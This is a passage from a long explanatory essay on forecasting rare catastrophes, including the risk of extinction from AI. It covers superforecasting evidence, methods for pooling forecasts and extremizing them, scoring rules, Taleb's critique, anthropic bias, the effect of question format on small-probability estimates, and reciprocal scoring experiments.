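Still, the finding affects how widely these methods work. Noise is the easiest fault to remove, because averaging forecasts removes it. If many people each watch a different unrelated toss, their forecasts will average 25%. But if they all believe the coin favors heads, the average will stay at 36% however many people there are. Pooling forecasts of an unfamiliar risk will therefore remove errors that differ from person to person, but not mistakes that everyone makes.

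### Did superforecasters beat the professionals?

The published evidence does not quite support the claim that made superforecasting famous. In November 2013, the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius reported that the tournament's top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average intelligence analyst with access to secret data.

The best evidence comes from a study by Seth Goldstein, who managed the tournament for IARPA, and his colleagues. They found that, on 139 questions from 2013 and 2014, the Good Judgment Project's best method for pooling its volunteers' forecasts was 34.7% more accurate than a prediction market in which intelligence analysts traded.

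Leech and Yagudin (2022), in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review for the research consultancy Arb, pointed out that this comparison involves two methods as well as two groups of people. The analysts used a market that apparently saw little trading, while a finely tuned algorithm combined the volunteers' forecasts. Goldstein's team found that a market of volunteers did about as well as the analysts' market. The plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts. Much of the 34.7% may therefore reflect the algorithm, and using it to pool the analysts' forecasts might have closed part of the gap.

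The review at first described the winners as superforecasters, following a 2017 paper by Mellers and others. A commenter, Tim Oliver, objected that the algorithm had drawn on thousands of ordinary volunteers and only a few dozen superforecasters. Yagudin initially defended the wording, but Good Judgment Inc. confirmed that the study had no separate pool of superforecasters, and the review now refers to the project's best pooling method instead.

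Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, two executives at Good Judgment Inc., replied that superforecasters can be compared with the analysts indirectly. The following year, superforecasters had their own market, and its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the algorithm that had beaten the analysts. This makes it plausible that superforecasters would have beaten the analysts too. But the two comparisons used different questions, and the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the market and the algorithm were equally accurate.

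It is also unclear how well the market represented the analysts. One commenter on the review noted that intelligence analysts tend to specialize, so an expert on the Horn of Africa may have been betting on the ruble. This would make analysts look worse than they are in their own fields. On the other hand, Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, notes that participants were a small, self-selected group who got regular feedback on their accuracy. They may have been better at forecasting than their colleagues.

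There is even less evidence about domain experts in general. Leech and Yagudin found surprisingly few studies comparing them with skilled forecasters. In the best one, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well, though forecasters had an advantage of around 3% in an unpublished extension. Leech and Yagudin were 99% confident that skilled forecasters beat the general public, but only 40% confident that expertise might bring significant benefits in complex fields such as machine learning. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment Inc. replied that most of the studies in the review had not included superforecasters, and that the best results come from combining forecasters with experts. Forecasters and experts later answered the same questions in the XPT.

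Volunteers using public information, with a good method for pooling their forecasts, can forecast more accurately than a thinly traded market of analysts who have access to secrets. This result gives governments a reason to try the methods, but it does not show how superforecasters compare with experts on AI.

### Combining forecasts

The method of pooling forecasts mattered a great deal in the comparison with the analysts, and it matters even more for small probabilities. The simplest method is to take the mean. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that this works almost entirely by reducing noise. But when most forecasts are close to zero, one high forecast can determine the mean.

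The median is the middle forecast when you put all the forecasts in order. It limits the effect of a wild answer, but it doesn't reflect how far the other forecasts are from the middle. If the person with the highest forecast raises it from 5% to 50%, the median doesn't change, even if that person has good evidence.

The geometric mean of odds is a compromise method for pooling forecasts. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so 20% means odds of 0.25. The pooled odds, o, are the nth root of the product of the n forecasts' odds, and the pooled probability is o/(1 + o). In odds, going from 0.1% to 1% is about as big a step as going from 1% to 9%, because each multiplies the odds by roughly ten. This suits rare events, where the difference between one in a thousand and one in a hundred is important. But if one person says 0%, the pooled probability is 0% whatever the others say.

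Each of these methods can also give some people more weight than others. The Good Judgment Project's winning formula gave more weight to forecasters who had been accurate or put in more effort, and it discounted old forecasts. Weighting by accuracy requires a track record on similar questions, which nobody has for human extinction.

The project's formula then extremized the result, raising the pooled odds to a power greater than 1 to push the probability away from 50%. This can help when forecasters have different evidence. Suppose two people start from 50% and each finds an independent piece of evidence that justifies 70%. Anyone who knew both facts would multiply the odds, 7/3 × 7/3, and arrive at 84%. The geometric mean of the two people's odds still corresponds to 70%, but squaring those pooled odds gives the correct 84%. If both people had read the same article, however, 70% would already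 be right and squaring would make the pooled forecast overconfident.

The right power depends on how much evidence people share, which nobody knows in advance, so the researchers estimated it from questions that had already resolved. Satopää, Jensen and colleagues (2014), in *Probability Aggregation in Time-Series*, developed a related correction using 166 questions and more than 2,300 forecasters. They looked for the single adjustment that gave the best scores across all the questions. One question would not have been enough, because once the answer is known, the best-scoring adjustment may be the one that pushes the forecast to 0% or 100%.

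According to Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, the project's full formula did up to 60% better than the simple mean of a control group's forecasts. Some of that gain must be due to better forecasters, since the control group was made up of different people. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler report that such algorithms generally do little for superforecasters, perhaps because their team discussions have already pooled much of the evidence.

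Prediction markets combine forecasts through trading. A contract might pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%. Anyone who thinks the true chance is higher can expect to profit by buying, which pushes the price up. People who are more confident can give their forecasts more weight by staking more money. Satopää and colleagues found that markets reduce both noise and bias and extract more information.

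Prediction markets have a mixed record against good polls of forecasters. Leech and Yagudin concluded that pooled forecasts generally beat markets as they existed in 2022, when many had few traders and small rewards. Trading has since grown enormously, reaching billions of dollars a month on the betting sites Kalshi and Polymarket. An analysis of 6,797 potentially useful markets on the two sites, published by Asterisk (2026), found that markets with more trading were more accurate if they lasted at least 90 days, but found no significant relationship for shorter ones. Most of the money goes to other kinds of markets, with sports making up about 90% of Kalshi's volume. Markets with little trading can be very wrong. In December 2021, a Kalshi market gave a 3% chance that weekly COVID cases in Germany would exceed a certain level, a week before the Omicron variant arrived and cases rose above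 it.

In *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim*, Karvetski compared Polymarket with superforecasters on 25 interest-rate decisions by four central banks. The superforecasters were more accurate, with an average Brier score of 0.102 against Polymarket's 0.126. Karvetski works for Good Judgment Inc., which sells the superforecasters' forecasts, and 25 decisions is a small sample, especially as central banks often move together. At the least, heavy trading does not guarantee that a market will beat a small group of skilled forecasters.

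### Five forecasts of a rare event

Suppose five people put the chance of some catastrophe at 0.1%, 0.3%, 1%, 5% and 30%. The median is 1% and the mean is about 7.3%. The geometric mean of the odds, which is the fifth root of their product, is about 0.0147, or a probability of 1.4%. Extremizing then raises 0.0147 to a power the researchers have chosen.

| Method | Pooled probability | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
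| Mean | 7.3% | 1 in 14 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.4% | 1 in 70 |
| Median | 1% | 1 in 100 |
| Geometric mean of odds, raised to the power 1.5 | 0.2% | 1 in 560 |
| Geometric mean of odds, raised to the power 2.5 | 0.003% | 1 in 38,000 |

The highest of the five people's forecasts is 300 times the lowest. Pooling those forecasts by different methods gives answers that vary by a factor of about 2,800, so the choice of method matters more than which person you believe.

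The mean depends heavily on the 30% forecast. Without it, the mean would fall from 7.3% to 1.6%, while the geometric mean would fall from 1.4% to 0.6%. The geometric mean is more sensitive to very low forecasts. If the lowest forecast were 0.001% instead of 0.1%, the mean would barely move, but the geometric mean would drop to 0.6%. Few people can say what evidence would lead them to choose 0.001% over 0.1%, or the reverse.

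Extremizing has the largest effect. On an ordinary question with a pooled forecast of 70%, raising the odds to the power 1.5 gives 78%, and raising them to the power 2.5 gives 89%. Either answer might be reasonable, and a few hundred resolved questions could show which power works better. Applied to the five forecasts above, the same two powers give answers that differ by a factor of 68.

A more basic problem is that extremizing pushes forecasts away from 50%. That makes sense if people would say 50% before they had any evidence, as in the example where two people each reached 70%. For a rare event, the starting point is much lower. Suppose two people both start from a base rate of 1%, and each finds independent evidence that raises their estimate to 5%. Each piece of evidence has multiplied the odds by about 5.2, so someone who knew both facts would arrive at around 22%. Squaring the pooled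 odds, which was exactly right in the earlier example, now gives 0.3%. That is below the 1% base rate, even though both people found evidence that the event was more likely.

Extremizing could instead push forecasts away from the base rate, but catastrophes from new technology have no base rate that everyone accepts. Researchers also cannot simply estimate a new extremizing exponent from past cases, because if events in some class each have a 1 in 560 chance, it takes about 560 resolved questions to expect one that happened. An exponent that worked well on elections and bond yields therefore does not show how far, or even in which direction, to adjust a forecast of 1%.

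## Why does skill on ordinary questions not settle skill on rare catastrophes?

IARPA's tournament left out very unlikely events, so its best forecasters showed only that they could tell, say, a 30% chance from a 60% one. Forecasting a catastrophe more often means telling a 0.1% chance from a 1% one. For a disaster that would kill 800 million people, that difference is 7.2 million expected deaths. Yet it barely affects a forecaster's score, and finding out which number was closer takes hundreds of questions.

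### How little a quiet record proves

Suppose Lena says 0.1% and Omar says 1% on each of 100 independent questions about rare events, and none of the events happens. The chance of that result is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%, if Lena's forecasts are right, and 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, if Omar's are. The record therefore favors Lena by about 2.5 to 1. Someone who initially thought each was equally likely to be right should now give Lena a 71% chance, which is far from conclusive. After 300 questions with no event, the evidence favors her by about 15 to 1.

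A single event would reverse this. Omar gave each event ten times the probability that Lena did, so if one of the first hundred had happened, the record would favor him by about 4 to 1. A record with no events can also easily mislead, because even if Omar is right about every question, there is a 37% chance that none of 100 events will happen and a 5% chance that none of 300 will.

Three hundred independent questions about catastrophes are hard to collect. Forecasters who answered one question a year on each of ten kinds of disaster would need thirty years to answer that many, and the disasters would not be independent, because wars cause famine and disease.

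A forecast from October 2026 shows the difficulty on a smaller scale. After a technician at a Siberian laboratory died of plague, Sentinel, a team of successful tournament forecasters, estimated a 0.7% chance that plague would kill more than 1,000 people worldwide in the next twelve months, with a range from 0.1% to 2.0% (Alexander, 2026, *Top Forecasters On The Plague*). The top of that range is twenty times the bottom. If the death toll does not exceed 1,000, the result will favor 0.1% over 2.0% by a ratio of only 1.02 to 1.

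### What a different scoring rule can change

The Brier score makes the problem worse, because it measures errors in percentage points. If an event has a 1% chance, a forecast of 0.1% worsens the expected score by (0.001 − 0.01)², or about 0.00008. If the chance is 50%, a forecast of 60% worsens it by 0.01, about 120 times as much. In a tournament that mixed ordinary and rare events, a forecaster could underestimate every rare risk tenfold and still finish near the top. The expected gap between Lena and Omar would reach twice the typical effect of luck after around 2,000 rare-event questions, compared with 400 questions in the earlier example of a forecaster who was ten points off on even chances.

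Under the logarithmic score, forecasting 0.1% when the true probability is 1% adds about 0.014 to the expected penalty, similar to the roughly 0.020 added by forecasting 60% when the true probability is 50%. For this reason, Karger and colleagues recommend logarithmic scoring for tournaments on existential risk.

The logarithmic score expresses the same weak evidence in other units without adding to it. After a hundred noes, the difference between Lena's total score and Omar's is the natural logarithm of 2.5. Lena gains about 0.009 on Omar with each question where nothing happens and loses 2.3 to him when an event occurs. She can lead for years before one does, and separating the two as reliably as before would still take about 1,100 questions.

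Some scholars would penalize underestimates of existential risk more heavily than overestimates, since missing a real threat is the worse mistake. Karger and colleagues oppose this because it would give forecasters a reason to exaggerate, which would damage their credibility. They would rather collect honest probabilities and let policymakers decide afterwards how much worse it is to miss a threat than to prepare for a false one.

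### Taleb's objection

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who wrote *The Black Swan*, thinks the problem is more fundamental than a shortage of data. In *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (2020), he argues that being good at yes-or-no forecasts is a different skill from managing exposure to losses. He tells of a trader who predicts that the market will rise, and whose boss is furious to learn that the trader has bet on a fall. The prediction and the bet are consistent if, for example, the market has a 90% chance of rising 1% and a 10% chance of falling 20%. It will probably rise, but betting on a fall makes money on average.

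The gap between probability and loss depends on how large the extreme cases can get. Some quantities have thin tails, which means values far from the average become rare very quickly. This is roughly true of height. People who are at least three standard deviations taller than average are, as a group, only about 3.3 standard deviations taller, so if you know how many people pass the threshold, you know nearly everything about how tall they are.

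Taleb's concern is with fat tails, which he attributes to such things as war casualties, company sales and market crashes. For the fat-tailed quantities he analyzes, the chance of exceeding a large threshold K is roughly L × K^(−α), where L is a constant and α measures how fast the tail thins out. A smaller α means a fatter tail. The average size of the events that exceed K is then

K × α/(α − 1).

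With α = 3, the average event beyond the threshold is 1.5 times as large as the threshold. With α = 1.15, a value Taleb uses in one illustration, it is 7.7 times as large however high the threshold is, so disasters have no typical size. Two forecasters might agree that a war has a 1% chance of killing more than a million people but expect very different losses, because one assumes α = 3 and the other α = 1.15. Multiplying 1% by a million deaths would understate the expected toll by a third if the first forecaster is right and by 87% if the second is.

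This is a strong objection to using "Will there be a major war?" to measure how much harm to expect. It is weaker when the harm has an upper limit. The threshold for a global catastrophe is the death of a tenth of humanity, so the worst case is only ten times as large. If we count every outcome beyond that limit as the death of everyone, the multiplier for α = 1.15 falls from 7.7 to about 3. The size of an extinction doesn't vary, at least when measured as the share of people then alive who die. Taleb accepts that some real outcomes are binary, such as whether a particular patient survives, and human extinction seems to be another.

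Forecasters can also partly answer the objection by predicting how severe events will be as well as whether they will happen. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), a dashboard of forecasts made by AI models, covers catastrophes at several levels of severity. Karger and colleagues propose asking forecasters for the death tolls that have a 25%, 1% and 0.1% chance of being exceeded, which directly describes the tail of the distribution. These methods elicit forecasts of the relevant quantities but can't ensure that the forecasts are accurate.

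Taleb's preferred alternative is extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that uses the largest values observed so far to estimate how likely still larger ones are. It works best with many observations of the same process. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) applies a related idea to AI models. The researchers estimate, for many different queries, the probability that a model will behave in an unwanted way. Most of the danger comes from the few queries where that probability is highest, so they study how the highest probabilities grow as the number of queries increases. The worst 1% of queries suggest what to expect from a hundred users' questions, and the worst 0.01% what to expect from ten thousand. An AI company can run as many queries as it can afford, but nobody can rerun history to see how often a new technology causes a catastrophe, so extreme value theory lacks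 data on new technologies just as forecasters do.

### Tetlock's reply, and what it concedes

Taleb had once praised Tetlock's early tournaments for exposing experts' poor calibration, and in 2013 the two tried to write a paper together but never finished it. Karger and colleagues say this was partly because Tetlock did not accept "anti-fragility", Taleb's program of making institutions robust to shocks, as an alternative to estimating probabilities.

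The argument had turned hostile by 2022, when Taleb and his coauthors published an article calling superforecasting a "masquerade" that tried to assess extreme risks with "sports-like" tournaments. Tetlock and colleagues replied that the tournaments had never been meant to assess extreme risks. They wrote that dismissing them for this reason is like dismissing a 30% improvement in human eyesight because people still cannot see predators miles away. They also challenged Taleb to be as open about the results of his own strategies for hedging extreme risks as IARPA had been about its forecasters.

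They also concede that there are "sound statistical reasons" to expect their methods' benefits to shrink toward zero as events become rarer. Their rough figures can illustrate why. They describe a superforecaster who warns of 50% of the events that happen and 16% of those that don't. An ordinary forecaster who also catches 50% of the events that happen warns of 31% of those that don't. If an event starts with a 50% chance, the superforecaster's warning should raise it to 76% and the ordinary forecaster's to 62%. If it starts at 0.1%, the warnings should raise it to 0.31% and 0.16%. So even if all the superforecaster's skill carried over to rare events, the advantage would shrink from 14 percentage points to about 0.15.

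The superforecaster's estimate is still nearly twice as high in relative terms, which could matter when billions of lives are at stake. Tetlock and colleagues say that neither they nor their critics know how far the benefits of forecasting skill extend. They hope statisticians will develop measures that stay reliable when events are scarce, because the usual measure of discrimination becomes unstable and eventually meaningless for very rare events. They point to one candidate, the symmetric extremal dependence index.

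The same uncertainty now applies to AI forecasters. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they match or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but that researchers still need to learn how this success declines on other kinds of questions.

Tetlock's side has the stronger argument on one point. Taleb advocates precaution against systemic risks but dismisses "frivolous" ones. Someone could tell a frightening story about genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, and deciding that the story is too far-fetched to act on requires a judgment about its probability. That judgment is harder to check if no one states a number.

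### The forecaster's dilemma

After a disaster, people look for whoever predicted it. After the financial crisis of 2008, newspapers celebrated the economists who had foreseen it. After an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, a court convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Italy's supreme court cleared the scientists in 2015 but upheld a reduced sentence for the official.

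*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that judging forecasters only on the disasters that occurred rewards those who always predict disaster. The paper simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a part that a good forecaster could know in advance and a larger part due to chance. A perfect forecaster predicted the knowable part. An "extremist" always added 2.5 to the perfect forecast, a huge exaggeration given that the outcomes had a standard deviation of 1.

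| Forecaster | Average error, all outcomes | Average error, largest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Always predicts the long-run average | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

Over all outcomes, the extremist's errors were about four times as large as the perfect forecaster's, but on the largest 5% of outcomes the extremist was more accurate. Extreme outcomes mostly occur when chance pushes the result upward, which no honest forecaster could have known in advance, so anyone who always guesses high will look prescient when judged on those outcomes alone.

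Judging probability forecasts only by the years when disaster struck can favor an alarmist. Suppose one person gives a 90% chance of disaster every year for a century, another gives 1% every year, and one disaster happens. In the disaster year, the first person has a Brier score of 0.01 and the second has 0.98, where lower is better. Over the whole century, the first averages 0.80 and the second 0.01.

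To avoid favoring alarmists, scorers can group cases by what forecasters said, as a calibration curve does, instead of by what happened. They can still emphasize extremes by asking forecasters for the chance that losses will exceed each of many thresholds, then applying the Brier score at every threshold with extra weight on the high ones. Lerch and colleagues favor such weighted rules because forecasters still do best by reporting what they believe. Scorers must fix the weights in advance and include years without catastrophes.

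This is a reason to be cautious about public figures in AI who are famous for having warned of a particular failure. Their warnings may have been well founded, but judging that requires the full list of their predictions, including those that didn't come true.

### When the reasoning itself may be wrong

A very small estimate has another weakness, which would remain even if every forecaster were honest and well scored. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a scientific report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. That number assumes that the report's argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. The probability that a reader needs is

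P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Here P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound, is one in a billion. Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. Multiplying those chances gives one in a million. Adding the report's one in a billion hardly changes that, so the total is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's estimate. If the catastrophe did happen, the argument would almost certainly have been flawed.

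The true error rate may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite a study which estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal faced as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1% to 2% of the time, even though such mistakes can be fatal. A check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in around 11% of the statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying.

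Ord and colleagues suggest estimating the chance that an argument is flawed by looking separately at its theory, model and calculations. In predicting whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, the theory might be Newton's account of gravity. The model includes the asteroid's position, speed and mass, and decisions such as whether to count the pull of other planets. The calculations derive a probability from the model. If each of the three has a 99% chance of being good enough, the whole argument has about a 97% chance, which leaves about a 3% chance that the final number is unreliable.

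A flaw in an estimate of one in a billion is more likely to mean that the risk is higher than reported, because nearly any other answer is higher. If the estimate were near 50%, a flaw could just as easily mean the risk is lower. Adjusting for possible flaws also matters only for small numbers. An adjustment that raises one in a billion a thousandfold would change a 10% estimate by a tiny fraction of a percentage point.

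A second argument can lower the estimated risk. If it is independent of the first, equally solid, and also puts the risk at one in a billion, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the risk when both are flawed is still one in a thousand, the total risk drops to about two in a billion. This calculation requires the arguments to be independent, and two papers built on the same physics could share a mistake.

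The weakest part of the calculation is the estimate of the risk if the argument is flawed. In the example, Ord and colleagues simply assume that this risk is one in a thousand. If it were one in a million, the total would be two in a billion and the report would be nearly right. Someone might defend the lower figure for a particle collider by pointing to natural collisions that have done no harm, but there is no comparable experience with AI systems more capable than people.

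The formula also fits a written argument better than a forecaster's judgment. In the 2023 project on AI risk, the skeptics' estimate was 0.12% and the concerned group's was 20%. If a skeptic's 0.12% followed from one line of reasoning, and the skeptic allowed a 5% chance that the concerned group's reasoning was right instead, the overall estimate should be about 1.1%. But if the skeptic had already allowed for being wrong, adjusting again would count the same doubt twice. It helps to ask forecasters whether their number already includes that doubt. Rowe and Beard, in a working paper on ways to estimate existential risk, recommend stating how much confidence an estimate deserves alongside the estimate.

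### The disasters nobody could have recorded

Humanity's survival so far is less reassuring about the risk of extinction than it seems. Anyone looking back will find no human extinction, however high the risk has been, because an extinction would have left nobody to look.

Suppose 1,000 inhabited planets each face a 50% chance of extinction per century, and another 1,000 each face a 0.1% chance. After five centuries, about 31 of the dangerous planets and 995 of the safe ones still have inhabitants. Historians on every surviving planet find five centuries without an extinction. Some philosophers think a historian can infer from this that their planet is probably safe, since most surviving planets are. Others argue that the record is not evidence either way, because no historian could have found anything else.

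The distortion is smaller for disasters that leave many survivors, such as most epidemics and wars, because people remain to record them. It is also smaller for evidence from places where nobody lived. The Moon's craters are a less biased record of asteroid impacts than the Earth's history, because human survival did not depend on the Moon avoiding large impacts.

Natural risks are also where forecasters agree most. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, says that experts and superforecasters in the XPT gave almost the same chance of extinction from natural causes by 2100, about 0.004%. He thinks this is because they had data on asteroids going back millions of years. The agreement doesn't prove that 0.004% is right, but it suggests that the groups' larger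 disagreements elsewhere don't come from experts inflating every small probability.

The record on nuclear war is short and harder to interpret. Tetlock and colleagues describe their critics' view that even centuries of waiting would provide only a single run of history, and that nobody will ever know how lucky humanity has been to avoid a third world war.

Scoring also gives forecasters an incentive to understate the risk of extinction. Suppose someone believes there is a 10% chance that humanity will be extinct by 2100. If humanity survives, a forecast of 0% will get a perfect Brier score of 0, while an honest forecast of 10% will get 0.01. If humanity dies out, nobody will score either forecast. A forecaster who cares only about the score should therefore say 0%. The Brier and logarithmic scores encourage honesty only if someone will be there to apply them whatever happens. Judging forecasters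 only on past disasters creates the opposite bias, because it rewards those who give high estimates of risk.

### Asking for very small numbers

Even someone with a considered view of a tiny risk may have trouble putting a number on it. The clearest evidence comes from a public survey that accompanied the XPT, in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the chance, as a percentage, that humanity would be extinct by 2100. The median answer was 5%, and the median for extinction caused by AI was 2%.

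In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample completed the phrase "1 in X" instead. They first saw ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), being killed by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Their median estimates were 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

| Question | Asked as a percentage | Asked as "1 in X", with examples | Ratio |
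|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction by 2100 | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

No change in the world could explain differences this large. Most of these people probably had no definite number in mind and were guided by how the question was asked. People usually see percentages for things like elections, where the numbers run from about 5% to 95%, while "1 in X" suggests lotteries and freak accidents. But the follow-up also added the examples, such as lightning, so we can't tell from the survey how much of the drop came from the change of format and how much from the examples.

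*Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* (2015) helps to separate the effect of the answer format from that of the example risks. A risk ladder is a list of familiar risks arranged by size for comparison. In three experiments, the researchers asked for estimates of unlikely hazards on different scales, such as "1 in X" and "X in 100,000". The scale strongly affected the answers, and the researchers found no evidence that seeing a ladder or a set of comparison risks reduced that effect. The comparisons did reduce gross overestimates of rare events. Both the format and the examples could therefore have lowered the answers in the XPT's survey.

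The wording of a question probably affects superforecasters and AI experts less than the general public, because superforecasters work with probabilities all the time and many AI experts had thought about extinction before anyone surveyed them. But a smaller effect could still matter. If a change of format lowered superforecasters' answers by a factor of only 100, a 1% chance of extinction would become 1 in 10,000. The ratio between two groups who answered in the same format is more trustworthy than either group's absolute number, though even the ratio could change if the format affects one group more.

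An older explanation for why estimates of small probabilities are so unstable is that people tend to ignore a remote possibility until somebody asks about it, and then give it too much weight. Karger and colleagues compare this to the Heisenberg effect in physics, because measuring something changes it. Asking about extinction may itself raise people's estimates of it.

Forecasters may also have a different outcome in mind from the one a question describes. Vasco Grilo, commenting on the institute's plans, noted that reducing eight billion people to 5,000 means killing 99.99994% of them. Forecasters may instead be thinking of a disaster that kills 99% or 99.99%, which would leave 80 million or 800,000 survivors. Grilo suggested asking about several levels in between.

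Karger and colleagues recommend checking whether forecasts are consistent with one another. For example, a forecaster who gives war a lower chance over the next three years than in one of those years alone has made a mistake that anyone can spot without waiting for the outcome. The researchers also suggest that forecasters practice in simulated worlds, where the true probabilities are known and rare events can be created as often as needed. This practice would give forecasters feedback that real catastrophes cannot, though skill in a simulation might not transfer to the real world.

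Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, announced that the Forecasting Research Institute would test whether top forecasters can tell probabilities like 0.001% and 0.000001% apart. It planned to use simulated worlds and to ask whether a risk was higher or lower than a familiar one, such as being struck by lightning. Some advocates of precaution argue that if forecasters cannot make this distinction, society should treat a forecast of 0.000001% as though it were 0.001%. Stan Pinsent, a commenter, doubted that forecasters would err equally in both directions. People rarely think about chances as small as one in a hundred million, so they may be much more likely to say 0.001% when they mean 0.000001% than the reverse.

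The institute does not appear to have published results from these tests. Karger said in the 2024 interview that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains", and that the XPT's numbers could be too high or too low.

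## How can a forecast be rewarded when the answer comes too late?

Most people who answer a question about 2100 today will not live to collect a prize for accuracy, and nobody could collect one for correctly predicting extinction. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, describes the same problem inside a company. If a manager promises an employee a bonus for accurately forecasting the risk of bankruptcy next quarter, the employee should say zero, because a bankrupt firm pays no bonuses.

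The manager could pay a flat fee and trust the answer. Many people would answer honestly, but a flat fee gives them no reason to spend a week on research. A small chance of being checked is enough to give them one. Someone forecasting whether ten published experiments will replicate has a reason to take care over all ten, even if researchers will repeat only one, as long as the forecaster doesn't know which. This doesn't work for extinction forecasts, which have no chance of being checked in time to reward the forecaster.

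### Predicting the other team

Reciprocal scoring replaces the missing answer with other people's forecasts. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose this procedure:

1. Recruit forecasters with strong records and divide them into two teams that cannot communicate.
2. Ask both teams the same question, such as the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100.
3. Find the median forecast of each team.
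4. Pay all the forecasters according to how close they came to the other team's median, using the squared distance.

If the other team's median is 3%, a forecaster who said 4% has a squared error of 0.0001, and one who said 13% has a squared error of 0.01. Both can learn their scores within days.

The idea goes back to the economist John Maynard Keynes, who in 1936 compared the stock market to a newspaper contest in which readers win by choosing the faces that most other readers find prettiest. Keynes warned that players in such contests stop judging the faces for themselves and instead guess what others will guess. Reciprocal scoring works only if its designers can prevent this.

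Karger and colleagues illustrate the danger with three forecasters who win a prize only if they all give the same number of pandemic deaths over the next century. Anna, Bob and Charlie could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modeling. In each case nobody gains by changing their answer alone, so the group could settle on any of these numbers. But suppose Anna always does the serious modeling, and Bob and Charlie know that someone in the group does. If they also believe that everyone who does the modeling will reach the same answer, they can win only by doing it too.

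That last belief is a strong assumption. Suppose Priya and Tom both start from 50% on some question, and each privately receives a clue that is right 70% of the time. Priya's clue points to yes, so she believes 70%. There is a 42% chance that Tom's clue points to no, in which case he believes 30%. She should expect his forecast to average about 53%, so if her pay depends on matching him, she should say 53% too. If Tom moves his forecast toward 50% for the same reason, she should say 50.5%. If each keeps adjusting for the other's adjustments, both end up reporting 50% and the organizer learns nothing from either clue.

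*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) discusses this pull toward the shared starting point and cites earlier work showing that simple payments for agreement bring out only what everyone already knows. The mathematical model in *Reciprocal Scoring* avoids the problem by assuming that forecasters have no shared starting point. Each receives an independent, unbiased estimate of the truth, which is then also their best guess of what the others will say. The model also assumes that forecasters care at least a little about being right. That assumption matters in the example too, because Priya's shading stops at 53% if Tom simply reports what he believes.

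### The experiment

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested whether people forecast as well when predicting other forecasters' answers as when predicting events. They recruited participants online and kept 1,284 after excluding those who rushed, failed comprehension checks or gave impossible answers. The ten questions covered quantities such as COVID-19 cases, the weather, share prices and oil prices on 30 June, so the answers were known within weeks. For each, participants gave a median estimate and four other percentiles to show their uncertainty.

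The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. They offered the first group, which they call the Brier condition, $100 prizes for the five forecasts closest to the outcomes. They offered the second group the same prizes for the forecasts closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. In the third group, five people won $100 by lottery, regardless of their forecasts. The researchers also scored another 17 participants, all superforecasters, against the outcomes.

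The table shows each group's median error, measured in standard deviations from the lottery group's average error. More negative numbers are better.

| Group | People | Median estimates only | All five percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Brier scoring | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On the main measure, reciprocal scoring did about as well as Brier scoring (p = 0.40), and both clearly beat the lottery. On the measure that used all five percentiles, Brier scoring was better (p = 0.03), and reciprocal scoring improved on the lottery by about two-thirds as much. The typical participant spent 44 minutes on the survey under reciprocal scoring, 41 under Brier scoring and 37 in the lottery group, so predicting other people did not make participants put in less effort.

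Lehmann points out that this was not quite a test of reciprocal scoring, in which two equal groups predict each other. Here, members of the public predicted superforecasters, who were themselves trying to predict the outcomes. Anyone who expected superforecasters to be nearly right had a simple reason to look for the truth. Two groups of experts, each rewarded only for matching the other, might behave differently and might be better at colluding.

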